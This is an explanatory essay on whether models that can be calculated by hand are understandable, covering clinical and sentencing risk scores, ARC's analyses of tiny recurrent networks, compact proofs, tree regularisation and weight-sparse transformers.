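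None of the studies tested people who work with a particular model every day. A loan officer who has scored a thousand applicants may know the weights by heart and notice an odd case at once, whereas participants in the apartment experiments used the model for a single short session. The models were also tiny. The largest networks needed perhaps 27 multiply-adds, about one two-billionth of what Mistral Large 4 needs for a single token, so the experiments don't measure how people's performance declines between those sizes. They do show that people can perform poorly even with models this small, at least when they have no special training or incentive.

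Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed some of the unusual apartments after seeing from the model's weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms when everything else stayed the same. Participants could also see the bathroom weight on their screens, but the researchers understood regression, had plenty of time and were looking for a fault.

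## Scores worked out by hand in hospitals and courts

Doctors, judges and lenders have long used models small enough to calculate by hand. To use a scoring system, a person adds up a few whole-number points and looks up the result in a table, so it easily meets Lipton's standard. Rudin notes that doctors have developed hundreds of these systems. One of the oldest scoring systems, a 1928 model by Burgess for predicting parole violations, gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant. A simulatable model can have bad inputs, but anyone who read the Burgess score could see what they were.

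### How a computer learns the points

Traditionally, a panel of experts chose the points for a score, or a statistician fitted a logistic regression and rounded its weights. Rounding can ruin the model's predictions. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) rounded the weights of a model that used records of 41,188 marketing calls to predict who would open a bank account. Every weight rounded to zero, so the score gave everyone the same probability, 11.9%. Scaling the weights up before rounding avoided this, but the predicted probabilities then missed the observed rates by 11.2 percentage points on average.

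A computer can instead search for the best whole numbers directly. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, described a method that weighs errors against the number of inputs. In its simplest form, the computer looks for the points that minimise

share of past cases misclassified + C × number of inputs used

The person building the score chooses C. If C is 0.01, the computer adds an input only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. The points must be whole numbers with no common factor, so 2, 4 and −6 would become 1, 2 and −3.

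This works for yes/no decisions, but a doctor often wants a probability. The 2016 method, RiskSLIM, therefore replaces the share of errors with a measure that also depends on how confident each prediction was. Let s be a patient's total, including a constant, and let y be 1 if the event happened and −1 if it did not. The predicted risk is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), and the computer minimises

average of log(1 + e⁻ʸˢ) + C × number of inputs used

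Suppose a patient had a seizure. A total score of 2 gives a predicted risk of 88% and a logistic loss of 0.13, while a total of −2 gives a risk of 12% and a loss of 2.13. A total of −0.1 also gives a risk below 50%, but its loss is only 0.74. Counting errors would treat the last two predictions as equally bad.

Finding this easy-to-use score is hard. With 24 candidate inputs, there are about 8.6 trillion ways to pick six and give each a non-zero whole number between −10 and 10. RiskSLIM avoids trying them all by building an estimate of the loss that is never too high and using it to discard ranges of points that cannot beat the best score found so far. It stops when nothing better can remain, which proves that no other allowed set of points fits the past data better. With limits of 20 minutes and five inputs, Ustun and Rudin obtained this proof for two of six data sets. The method did not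 finish the proof for the marketing calls, but its score's predictions differed from the observed rates by only 1.3 percentage points on average.

The bank employee who found the loan points by trial and error could have used RiskSLIM to check whether they were the best available for last year's files. Even the best points for those files might do badly on next year's files.

### One patient's seizure risk

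RiskSLIM produced a score called 2HELPS2B, which hospitals can use to decide how long to monitor a patient's brain activity. Some seizures have no outward signs and appear only on an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Struck, Ustun and colleagues developed the score from 5,427 recordings at three American hospitals (*Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, 2017).

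Suppose a patient has had a seizure before, and her EEG shows discharges that repeat once a second on one side of the brain, with fast activity superimposed on them.

| Finding | Points if present | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 | 0 |
| Periodic discharges on one side or independently on both, or rhythmic slow waves on one side | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier seizure | 1 | 1 |
| Sporadic epileptiform discharges (isolated spikes or sharp waves) | 1 | 0 |
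| Repeating pattern faster than twice a second | 1 | 0 |
| Superimposed fast, sharp or rhythmic activity | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **3** |

The doctor then looks up the total. In *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020) checked the score's predictions on 2,111 new patients at six centres.

| Total | Predicted risk of a seizure | Observed in the original recordings | Observed in the new patients |
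|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 | 88% | 84% | 93% (5 or more) |
| 6 or 7 | over 95% | 92% (no patient had 7) | included above |

The patient's risk is 50%. Without the earlier seizure it would be 27%, and if the discharges came more than twice a second it would be 73%. The calculation takes about a minute. The predicted risks come from the logistic formula with the total minus 3 in place of s, but the doctor doesn't have to calculate an exponential because the table lists the risk for every possible total.

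The new patients' results were close to the predictions, although the score underestimated the risk at a total of 2 points in both groups. The score was almost as accurate as an unrestricted logistic regression, which used 21 variables and fractional weights. Given one recording with a seizure and one without, the score ranks the one with a seizure higher about 82% of the time, compared with 84% for the regression.

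The score is simulatable because it starts from six findings rather than the raw EEG recording. A specialist still has to recognise those findings, which is the hard part of the work. The total also depends on how the findings are defined. The 2017 paper's summary of the score counts generalised rhythmic delta activity, a pattern of slow waves on both sides of the brain, towards the items for speed and superimposed activity, but the 2020 paper excludes it from both. A patient whose only finding is this pattern, at 2.5 waves a second with sharp activity superimposed, would get 2 points under the first wording and none under the second. Struck and colleagues recommend at least 24 hours of monitoring for a total of 2 but only one hour for a total of 0, so two doctors could both add correctly and monitor the same patient for different lengths of time. They present the narrower definition as the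 original one, so the earlier wording was probably imprecise.

### Mistakes on the ward

Nurses use a similar score, called an early warning score, to notice when a patient is getting worse. They convert each vital sign into points, add them up, and should call for help if the total is high. *'Errors' and omissions in paper-based early warning scores* (Clifton, Clifton and colleagues, 2015) examined 16,795 sets of observations from 200 patients on a surgical ward in Oxford. The score had five vital signs, and staff were supposed to raise an alert if any one of them earned 3 points or the total reached 4. Research nurses copied the paper charts into a database, which let the researchers compare the recorded scores with the correct ones.

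Of the 13,079 complete sets, 16.9% contained a mistake in the points, the total or both. Staff failed to record an alerting score in 515 (33%) of all 1,554 sets that should have led to an alert.

The overall error rate understates the difficulty of the task, because many patients had normal vital signs and a total of zero, which leaves nothing to add. Mistakes appeared in only 3% of the sets during stable runs of zeros, compared with 28% during stable runs of higher totals. The error rate was highest, at 55%, for the first observation after a run of zeros. Staff may have expected another zero, but this is when the score should give its first warning.

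Clifton and colleagues describe errors in the points and in the totals as equally common, but most mistakes seem to have begun with converting measurements into points rather than with adding the points up. They counted a total as wrong if it differed from the fully correct one, so a nurse who gave a vital sign the wrong points and then added correctly would usually have made both errors. Of the 2,212 sets with a mistake, 2,114 had wrong points for at least one vital sign. In the other 98, or 0.7% of the complete sets, only the total was wrong.

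Converting a measurement into points can be fiddly. In NEWS2, the early warning score that NHS England endorses, a breathing rate of 24 scores 2 points and a rate of 25 scores 3. *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* reproduces the NEWS2 table, which has two scales for oxygen saturation. A patient breathing ordinary air with a saturation of 93% gets 2 points on one scale and none on the other.

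Some of the apparent mistakes may have been deliberate. After staff wrongly recorded no alert, the next set of observations needed no alert 73% of the time, compared with 46% after a correct alert. Clifton and colleagues infer that staff noticed signs of improvement that the score left out. But patients who only just reach the threshold are easier to mis-score and more likely to fall below it next time. The comparison doesn't separate these patients from those far above the threshold, so it can't show how much of the difference came from good judgement.

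Other studies have found similar or higher error rates. Clifton and colleagues cite one that found mistakes in 36% of observation sets. The review *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* describes a study in which staff miscalculated the national score for 18.9% of patients, and a simulation in which only 11% of trained nurses worked out a related score correctly.

Computers can remove much of the error in scoring by hand. At one children's hospital, audits often found hand-calculated scores that did not match the vital signs on the same chart, and *AutoPEWS* reports that automatic calculation improved accuracy. A computer will still give the wrong total if someone types in the wrong breathing rate.

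The early warning scores are simulatable by any reasonable standard, and staff calculated most of them correctly. But a nurse may still make mistakes when looking after several other patients, a distraction that participants in the laboratory experiments didn't have.

### COMPAS and a list of three rules

An American judge who receives a COMPAS score cannot check it. The calculation uses more than 130 factors, and the company that sells COMPAS keeps the formula secret. Rudin reports that typing errors seem to be common and have sometimes determined whether a person got bail. If staff enter each factor wrongly 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, 73% of surveys with 130 factors will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of surveys with three factors.

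A defendant who sees his survey might spot a wrong answer, but without the formula he can't tell whether it changed his score. A judge also can't see what the score leaves out. COMPAS doesn't factor in the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

Rudin says a model may be a black box because it is too complicated for anyone to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. She places COMPAS in the second group, because experts designed it without machine learning and its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if the company published it. Elsewhere in the paper she calls it overly complicated. The two descriptions are compatible if she means that a person could follow the formula but staff cannot reliably fill in so many answers. If each factor took one multiply-add, the calculation would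 take about 22 minutes at 10 seconds a step.

The distinction matters because publishing the formula would end the company's secrecy, but publication does not make every model simulatable. Nobody can work through the computation of Mistral Large 4, even though Mistral has published its weights.

As an alternative to COMPAS, Rudin offers a list of rules that a learning algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if

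1. the person is male and aged 18 to 20, or
2. the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
3. the person has more than three prior offences.

If none of the list's rules apply, it predicts no arrest. Rudin describes the list as being as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data, with similar rates of true and false positives and negatives. This suggests that the other factors in COMPAS add little to its accuracy there. The two models can still disagree about individual people, since they can make the same number of mistakes about different people.

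A 22-year-old with two prior offences can see that the second rule applies to him. If one of those offences was someone else's, he can show that the prediction should change. A 19-year-old man with no record can see that the list predicts his arrest from his age and sex alone, and he may reasonably object that this is unfair even though the rule is published.

### Whether people need to see inside

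Rudin favours interpretable models partly because she thinks they usually perform as well as black boxes when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age and prior offences. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed in performance by at most 1%, but being able to interpret the results helped her team correct the data and improve the predictions. She proposes forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions if an equally good interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require companies to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task.

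She admits that good interpretable models take expertise and computing time to build, but considers the harm from a flawed model worse. She says she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, but she is drawing on her own projects and allows for a broad definition of interpretability, so it doesn't follow that a hand-calculated score would always be good enough. A model that read the raw EEG, for example, would probably need far more steps than 2HELPS2B.

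The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people can address the problems they attribute to opacity without knowing a model's inner workings. Several of the cases above partly support her argument. Researchers validated 2HELPS2B by comparing its predictions with what happened to new patients, which they could have done even if a company had calculated the totals and kept the points secret. A court could catch typing errors in COMPAS by having a second person enter the answers. Judges would need only a list of the inputs to see that the seriousness of the crime is not among them.

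These checks work less well for a defendant who disputes his own result. The company could correct an error in his answers and run COMPAS again to see whether the error mattered, but he would have to rely on the company to do it. He still couldn't argue that the formula gives too much weight to some factor. With the three rules, he could do both himself.

Staff in the ward studies made many mistakes with scores that they could have checked themselves, which weakens one part of the case for hand calculation. But a model is still simulatable when a computer does the routine work. Software can add up the points and print them beside the total, so that a nurse who doubts the result can check the addition.

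## Small neural networks that can be calculated by hand

The items in a hospital score have obvious meanings, so a nurse who can add up the score usually has some idea of why it works. Small neural networks are a better test of whether calculation alone brings understanding, because a person can work through one without knowing why its answers are right. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. ARC believes it more or less fully understands networks with up to 32 parameters. It also put substantial effort into a network with 432 parameters, but failed to understand it fully.

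ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 5, 7, 2, the answer is the first position. People can do this at a glance, and they know what the inputs and outputs mean, so any difficulty in understanding these networks must come from the calculation in between.

### A forward pass with two numbers

These networks are recurrent, which means that they read a sequence one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. Between steps, a list of hidden units, h, holds the intermediate results. For a sequence of n numbers, x₀ to xₙ₋₁, the calculation is

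h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(A hₜ + B xₜ), for t = 0, 1, …, n − 1

scores = C hₙ

A, B and C are grids of weights. A combines the units' previous values, B brings in the new number, and C turns the final values into one score for each position. The network's answer is the position with the highest score.

The smallest network that ARC analyses in detail has two hidden units and 10 parameters. It reads only two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. After studying the trained network, ARC wrote an idealised version by hand, in which every weight is 1 or −1. If we call the inputs a and b and the hidden units u and v, the forward pass for 3 and 1 is as follows.

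| Step | Unit u | Unit v |
|---|---|---|
| Read a = 3 | ReLU(a) = 3 | ReLU(−a) = 0 |
| Read b = 1 | ReLU(−u + v + b) = ReLU(−2) = 0 | ReLU(u − v − b) = ReLU(2) = 2 |
| Scores | first position: u − v = −2 | second position: v − u = 2 |

The second position has the higher score and holds the 1, so the answer is correct. The calculation takes 16 multiply-adds, including some multiplications by zero. At the assumed 10 seconds each, that is less than three minutes of work.

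We can use a little algebra to work out what the network does with any pair of numbers, not just 3 and 1. After the first step, u − v equals a, whether a is positive or negative. The second step therefore gives ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a − b), and the scores are b − a and a − b. The smaller number gets the higher score, so the network is right for any two different numbers. The algebra takes no longer than the forward pass, and it also explains why the network works.

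### Deducing how often the trained network is wrong

The trained version has less convenient weights and makes occasional mistakes. ARC worked out how often from the weights. It first rescaled the units so that their input weights became 1 and −1, which doesn't change any answer. If a is positive, the units then end with the values

u = ReLU(b − r × a) and v = ReLU(s × a − b)

where r is at most 1 and s is at least 1. There are three cases.

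- If b is greater than s × a, only u is on, and the network chooses the first position. This is right, because a is smaller.
- If b is less than r × a, only v is on, and the network chooses the second position, which is also right.
- If b lies in between, both units are on. The network then compares k × a with m × b, where k and m are combinations of its weights.

A negative a gives three similar cases, so there are six linear regions in all. The network can give a wrong answer only in the two regions where both units are on, and only if k and m differ. ARC found that k and m agree to within about 1 part in 2,048. If k were larger than m by that much, the network would wrongly choose the second position for the pair 1 and 1.0003.

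The error rate can be worked out from a graph with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis. The network should change its answer along the diagonal where a equals b, but it changes along a slightly tilted line instead. The pairs it gets wrong lie in two thin slivers between these lines, one on each side of the origin. Together they span 1/2,048 radians, out of 2π for the full circle. ARC draws the numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero, which makes every direction equally likely, so the error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network.

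### From 10 parameters to 432

Larger networks in the family have more hidden units and read longer sequences. With d hidden units and n numbers, a forward pass takes n × (d² + d) + n × d multiply-adds. The network with 432 parameters needs 10 × (256 + 16) + 160 = 2,880, far more than its number of parameters, because it uses most of its weights ten times.

| | 10 parameters | 32 parameters | 432 parameters |
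|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Numbers in the sequence | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 99.99% | 98.5% | 95.3% |
| Multiply-adds for one answer | 16 | 72 | 2,880 |
| Time at 10 seconds each | 2 min 40 s | 12 minutes | 8 hours |
| Does ARC think it understands the network? | yes | more or less | no |

For the 32-parameter network, ARC again analysed the linear regions, but used approximate symmetries between them to avoid checking each one separately. Applying what it had learned, ARC also built a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

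The 432-parameter network has too many regions for this, since their number can grow exponentially with the number of steps. ARC instead looked for units with a recognisable function and found five. The table shows the value each unit would have after the network reads 5, 7 and 2 if ARC's descriptions were exact. The largest number counts as zero if all the numbers are negative.

| Unit | Approximate meaning | Value after 5, 7, 2 |
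|---|---|---|
| 2 | largest number before the latest one | 7 |
| 4 | how far the latest number raised the largest so far | 0 |
| 7 | largest number so far, minus the latest | 7 − 2 = 5 |
| 6 | the same, ignoring the number just before the latest | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 1 | the same, ignoring the number two before the latest | 7 − 2 = 5 |

Units 6 and 7 differ because ignoring the 7 lowers the largest number from 7 to 5, which shows that 7 is the largest number and 5 the second-largest. ARC extended the idea by building a network by hand that finds the largest number with each of the ten positions left out in turn. This hand-built network is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 hidden units, while the trained network has only 16.

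ARC's analysis stopped there. Most of the other 11 units have denser connections, so it is harder to isolate what they do. ARC could not match most of the trained units to units in the hand-built network. Its descriptions of the five units are approximations, with larger errors for the more complicated units, and it did not work out how much these errors matter.

### Proofs about an earlier network

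ARC tests its understanding of a network by checking whether it can deduce the network's accuracy. This approach grew partly out of work that ARC funded. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

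A transformer gives each item in its input a share of attention, which determines how much that item affects the output. The researchers analyzed one transformer and found that it used a simple mechanism. It gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that was smaller by one, then copied the number that received the most. Measurements on the other networks fitted the same description.

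They then tried to prove how accurate the networks were. In each proof, a computer uses the weights to calculate a lower bound on the network's accuracy. They tried 102 types of proof, and the averages for three of these show what they gained and lost by using the mechanism.

| Method of proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million sequences | about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
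| Divide the network into its main paths and check each | about 34 million | 95% |
| Use the full description of the mechanism | about 2 million | 70% |

A proof based on the mechanism is far shorter, but it guarantees less because it must assume the worst case for everything the description leaves out. The leftover parts of these networks were small and had little effect in practice. But Gross and colleagues could not give a short proof that these effects never add up, so the assumed worst case soon becomes much worse than the networks' actual behavior.

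They also found that the guarantee was tighter for networks that matched the description more closely, even when the proofs were equally long. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a general way to test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

ARC concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes estimates that assume there is no further structure until someone points it out. People already reason this way about π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of its digits are zeros, but a tenth is the sensible estimate unless someone finds a pattern. For the network that finds the largest of four numbers, ARC's estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs had.

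### Matching a random sample

ARC uses the term "mechanistic estimate" for an estimate of a network's accuracy deduced from its weights. The usual alternative is to run the network on random inputs and count the right answers. ARC's practical standard is that a mechanistic estimate should be at least as close to the truth, on average, as an estimate from random sampling that uses the same amount of computing.

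For the 432-parameter network, a sample of 100 sequences takes 288,000 multiply-adds and typically estimates the accuracy to within about 2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate would have to be as accurate with the same budget. Since a single estimate could be close by luck, ARC suggests altering the weights at random many times and averaging the squared error over the altered networks. An estimate of 10%, based only on there being ten positions to choose from, would require no analysis but be very poor.

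ARC's analysis of the 10-parameter network easily meets the standard. The analysis took a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of pairs to be as precise. For the 32-parameter network, ARC roughly matched sampling. It has not matched sampling for the 432-parameter network, and would consider it a major research breakthrough if someone did.

ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", according to a 2026 overview of its research. The main rule is never to assume that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an estimator starts with an explanation that predicts an average output of 0, then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Someone relying on sampling would estimate an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator may change its estimate only for those 100 inputs and must keep 0 for the rest, unless it also has an explanation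 of why the network outputs 1.

### Counting surprises

ARC's stricter standard is surprise accounting. It measures in bits how surprising a network's accuracy remains once we have an explanation, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. An explanation also costs bits if it depends on things that just happened to work out. The total is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

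ARC introduced the method with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight yes/no inputs and always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, getting TRUE for all 256 possible inputs is as surprising as 256 heads in a row, so the total is 256 bits. A first explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. Noticing this adds 1 bit, and about 106 bits of surprise remain. A fuller explanation is that one half of the circuit always gives the opposite of the other half, so one of them must be TRUE. Checking that all the gates follow this pattern takes 23 bits, and no surprise remains.

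For the 10-parameter network, ARC counted the surprises as follows.

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 weights in A is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of two coefficients is larger, in the 4 regions where one unit is on | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2,048, in the 2 regions where both units are on | 22 |
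| **Total** | **40** |

The last check adds 11 bits of surprise for each region, because the probability of such a close match is about 1 in 2¹¹. Almost no surprise remains after that, since the calculated error rate is nearly exact.

ARC claims full understanding if the total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that went into the network, which is roughly how far training had to narrow down the possible weights. It thinks 40 bits is plausible for this network, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. This is a judgement, and the count depends on which alternatives we consider. Noticing an OR gate counts as 1 bit if the only other possibility was an AND gate, but as 4 bits if all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely.

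### Asking too much of understanding

These standards arguably demand more than most people mean by understanding. A mechanic can understand an engine without being able to calculate how often it will fail to start. By this everyday standard, Gross and colleagues understood how their network finds the largest number, even though the proof based on their full description of it guaranteed only 70% accuracy.

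ARC's standards guard against a real risk that a plausible description may leave out most of what matters. For example, the five units in the 432-parameter network suggest a method for finding the second-largest number, and a hand-built network that uses this method works well. But we don't know whether the trained network gets most of its answers that way.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where ARC also posted its article, later found that a formula based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared accounts for about 99% of the variation in four of the units. The commenter had only partly worked out how the weights produce this pattern, and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

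Another reader, Martin Keane, proposed that the network stores that position as an angle on a spiral. The values of the hidden units trace the spiral as the network reads the sequence, and the output weights convert the angle reached into a position. An adjustment about a quarter of the size separates cases where the largest number comes before the second-largest from cases where it comes after. Keane also found that switching off almost any unit greatly reduces the accuracy, so describing only a few units will not be enough. He wrote that he did not fully understand how the network works.

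These accounts explain much more than a list of weights does, and someone with a relaxed standard might say we now understand the network fairly well. But the accounts rely partly on patterns the readers observed while running the network. Someone replying to Keane asked whether he could use his account to estimate the accuracy, which would require deducing those patterns from the weights.

ARC's standards are also weaker than the everyday one in that they don't require anyone to understand anything. ARC expects that a full explanation of a large network may be as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use the explanation to produce the estimate. ARC therefore describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

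### Progress with random networks

In May 2026, ARC researchers Wu, Lecomte and colleagues showed in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that a mechanistic estimate can outperform sampling for some much larger networks. They studied ordinary layered networks with random weights. Their method starts with the averages and correlations of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, without running any inputs through the network. It can also include further quantities that describe how far the values depart from a normal distribution.

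The method was in some cases over 100 times as efficient as sampling for networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for networks that use polynomials in place of ReLU, its advantage grows as the layers get wider if the number of layers stays fixed. But the most detailed version they tested did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers.

Unlike these networks, the 432-parameter network has only 16 hidden units, applies them ten times in a row, and gets its accuracy from training. Wu and colleagues leave narrow and very deep networks as open problems and call trained networks a key challenge. A random network hasn't learned anything, so predicting its average output doesn't require explaining a learned skill.

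ARC has reported some progress with trained two-layer networks, but its 2026 overview says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case in which an estimate has to use a network's structure. ARC and the company AIcrowd are running a contest for better estimates, also limited to random networks, with total prizes of at least $100,000 in the later rounds. The contest page calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". By late September 2026, ARC's blog had listed no solution for the 432-parameter network.

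In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director writes that nobody can use an analysis of how the language model GPT-5.6 works to predict how often it will solve a simple type of maths problem. He thinks an explanation very probably exists. But he gives less than a 50% chance that finding such explanations is not much harder than training the networks, and about a 10% chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals in time.

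### Carrying out a calculation and understanding it

A clerk needs eight hours to calculate the 432-parameter network's answer for one sequence of ten numbers. If one of the numbers changes, she may have to start again. Participants in Slack and colleagues' experiment did no better than chance at judging the effect of a change without recalculating. After working through 100 random sequences, which would take 800 hours, the clerk would know roughly how often the network is right, but she still wouldn't know why it is right or which kinds of sequence it gets wrong.

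Even running a network on every possible input may not help a person understand it. Gross and colleagues' longest proof does this and establishes the network's accuracy exactly, but it treats the network as a black box. The algebra for the idealised 10-parameter network also covers every input, but by giving a reason that applies to all of them. Following the steps of a calculation produces one output, whereas someone who understands a network should be able to say what it will do across many inputs without trying each one.

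The 32-parameter network takes only 12 minutes to calculate by hand, which is reasonable by almost any standard, yet ARC needed a lengthy analysis of it and is still not certain that it understands it fully. So a simulatable network can be hard to understand, even if eight hours is too long for the 432-parameter network to count as simulatable. The 432-parameter network is also small, since a person could read all its weights in about seven minutes at one per second.

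A better reply is that simulatability is only one of Lipton's three kinds of transparency. He said that fully understanding a model requires being able to step through it, but a model can meet that requirement and still not be understood. On this view, the 432-parameter network mainly lacks decomposability, because nobody has found a clear meaning for most of its units.

This seems right as a defence of Lipton's definition. But it doesn't help anyone who recommends a model on the grounds that people who can calculate its output will understand it. Anyone making that argument would also need a reason to think the steps will make sense to the person following them, as the items in a hospital score usually do.

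Calculation can still help a person understand the network if they choose inputs that test an idea. Keane set every number except the two largest to zero and found that the network's accuracy rose to 100%, which suggests its mistakes come from interference by the other eight. A person could run the same test by hand, but each sequence would take up to a full working day.

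## Language models trained to have few connections

ARC studies networks without changing how they are trained. Researchers can also change the training to make the finished network easier to follow. Wu, Hughes and colleagues made an early attempt in *Beyond Sparsity* (2017). They quoted Lipton's definition of simulatability and asked whether they could train deep networks that a small, simulatable model would closely approximate.

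### Training a network to resemble a tree

Training normally reduces a measure of error. Wu, Hughes and colleagues added a penalty, called tree regularisation, so that their training minimised

error + λ × average path length

To find the path length, a program fits a decision tree to the network's current predictions and counts the average number of tests the tree applies to an input. The number λ sets how much accuracy the researchers will give up for a shorter path. Training follows the slope of the quantity being minimised, but a fitted tree provides no slope to follow. The researchers therefore trained a second, smaller network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights, and used the slope of that estimate.

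The tree penalty was tried on the records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, among other data. Among networks whose trees needed only 2 to 10 tests, those trained with the tree penalty predicted better than those trained with standard penalties on the size of the weights. They were 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to rank a patient who had the outcome above one who did not.

A sepsis specialist then looked at two of the trees. He found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible because it tested measurements related to breathing. The tree for death in hospital gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some young patients with organ failure a low risk, so the researchers suspected that the records were missing something important.

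The specialist could step through the tree rather than the network itself. At 10 seconds a test, a path of 25 tests takes about four minutes. A network with 50 hidden units, the size for which the researchers report fidelity on the medical data, needs about 13,000 multiply-adds for each hour of a patient's records. At 10 seconds each, those would take about 36 hours by hand. But the tree is a surrogate, and its fidelity to the network ranged from 81% to 93% across the tasks. Fidelity was lowest for death in hospital, so a doctor looking at the strange branches of that tree couldn't be sure that the network made the same strange predictions.

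A single tree is sometimes a poor imitation of the whole network. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) therefore also trains networks to resemble a small tree within each of several groups of inputs chosen in advance. The trees may then imitate the network better, but working through the network itself takes as many steps as before.

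### Forcing weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to simplify the computation itself by training transformers on Python code while keeping almost all the weights at exactly zero. A person can skip multiplications by zero, so such a model takes fewer steps to work through than an ordinary, dense one of the same size.

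The researchers also hoped that the model's parts would be easier to understand. In a dense network, a unit often responds to several unrelated things, and a concept may be spread over many units. If each unit has only a few connections, there is little room to spread a concept this way.

After every training step, a program keeps the largest weights in each grid and sets the rest to zero. It keeps every weight at first, then gradually lowers the number over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is left. The researchers also limited the units so that about one in four is nonzero at any time.

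The model has one dense part, a table of how likely each token is to follow any other. The table means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it has more than four million entries, but each prediction uses only one row.

### Cutting out a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks that each require the model to choose between two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and another is to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, a program looks for the smallest circuit with an average loss of at most 0.15, roughly that of a model that gives the right token a probability of 86%.

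A circuit here consists of nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron, a single channel in an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. The program learns an on/off switch for every node to minimise a combination of the loss and the number of nodes left on.

Switching a node off means fixing its value at its average over the training text, which is called mean ablation. In the loan score, mean ablation of "years at current address" would subtract the same average, say 4, for every applicant. The totals would stay in their usual range but would no longer depend on how long each applicant had lived at their address. If the decisions were still right, that information was not needed to make them.

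The researchers also did the reverse, ablating each circuit's nodes and leaving the rest of the network intact. Performance on the tasks fell sharply, so by this test the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that was equally good at predicting code in general, when both were compared at the same task loss. If a sparse model's circuit had 100 edges, a person who spent 10 seconds on each could go through them once in about 17 minutes. The dense model's circuit would have about 1,600 edges and take nearly four and a half hours.

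### Closing a string

The clearest circuit determines how to close a string, and has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It is part of a transformer, in which each token has a list of numbers, called channels, that the layers read from and add to. An attention head moves information from one token to another. It multiplies a number at the current token (the query) by a number at each token so far (the key), and converts the products into shares that add up to 1. It then uses those shares to take a weighted average of a third number (the value) across those tokens.

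The circuit works as follows.

1. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another neuron in that layer gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the type of mark as its value. Its query is always positive, so it attends mostly to the opening mark.
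4. The head copies the type of mark to the current token. A positive number leads the model to close the string with a double mark, and a negative number with a single one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the query is 1, the opening mark's key is 5, and the keys of five other tokens are 0. The opening mark then gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + 5), or 97% of the attention. If its value is 2 and the other values are 0, the head's output is 1.9. If the opening mark is instead a single quotation mark, with a value of −2, the output is −1.9.

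Computing the nine edges for six tokens takes at most 54 multiply-adds, which a person could do in nine minutes. The exponentials and a rescaling step in each layer would take some more time. The person would also know why the answer was right, unlike a clerk who spends 12 minutes working through ARC's 32-parameter network.

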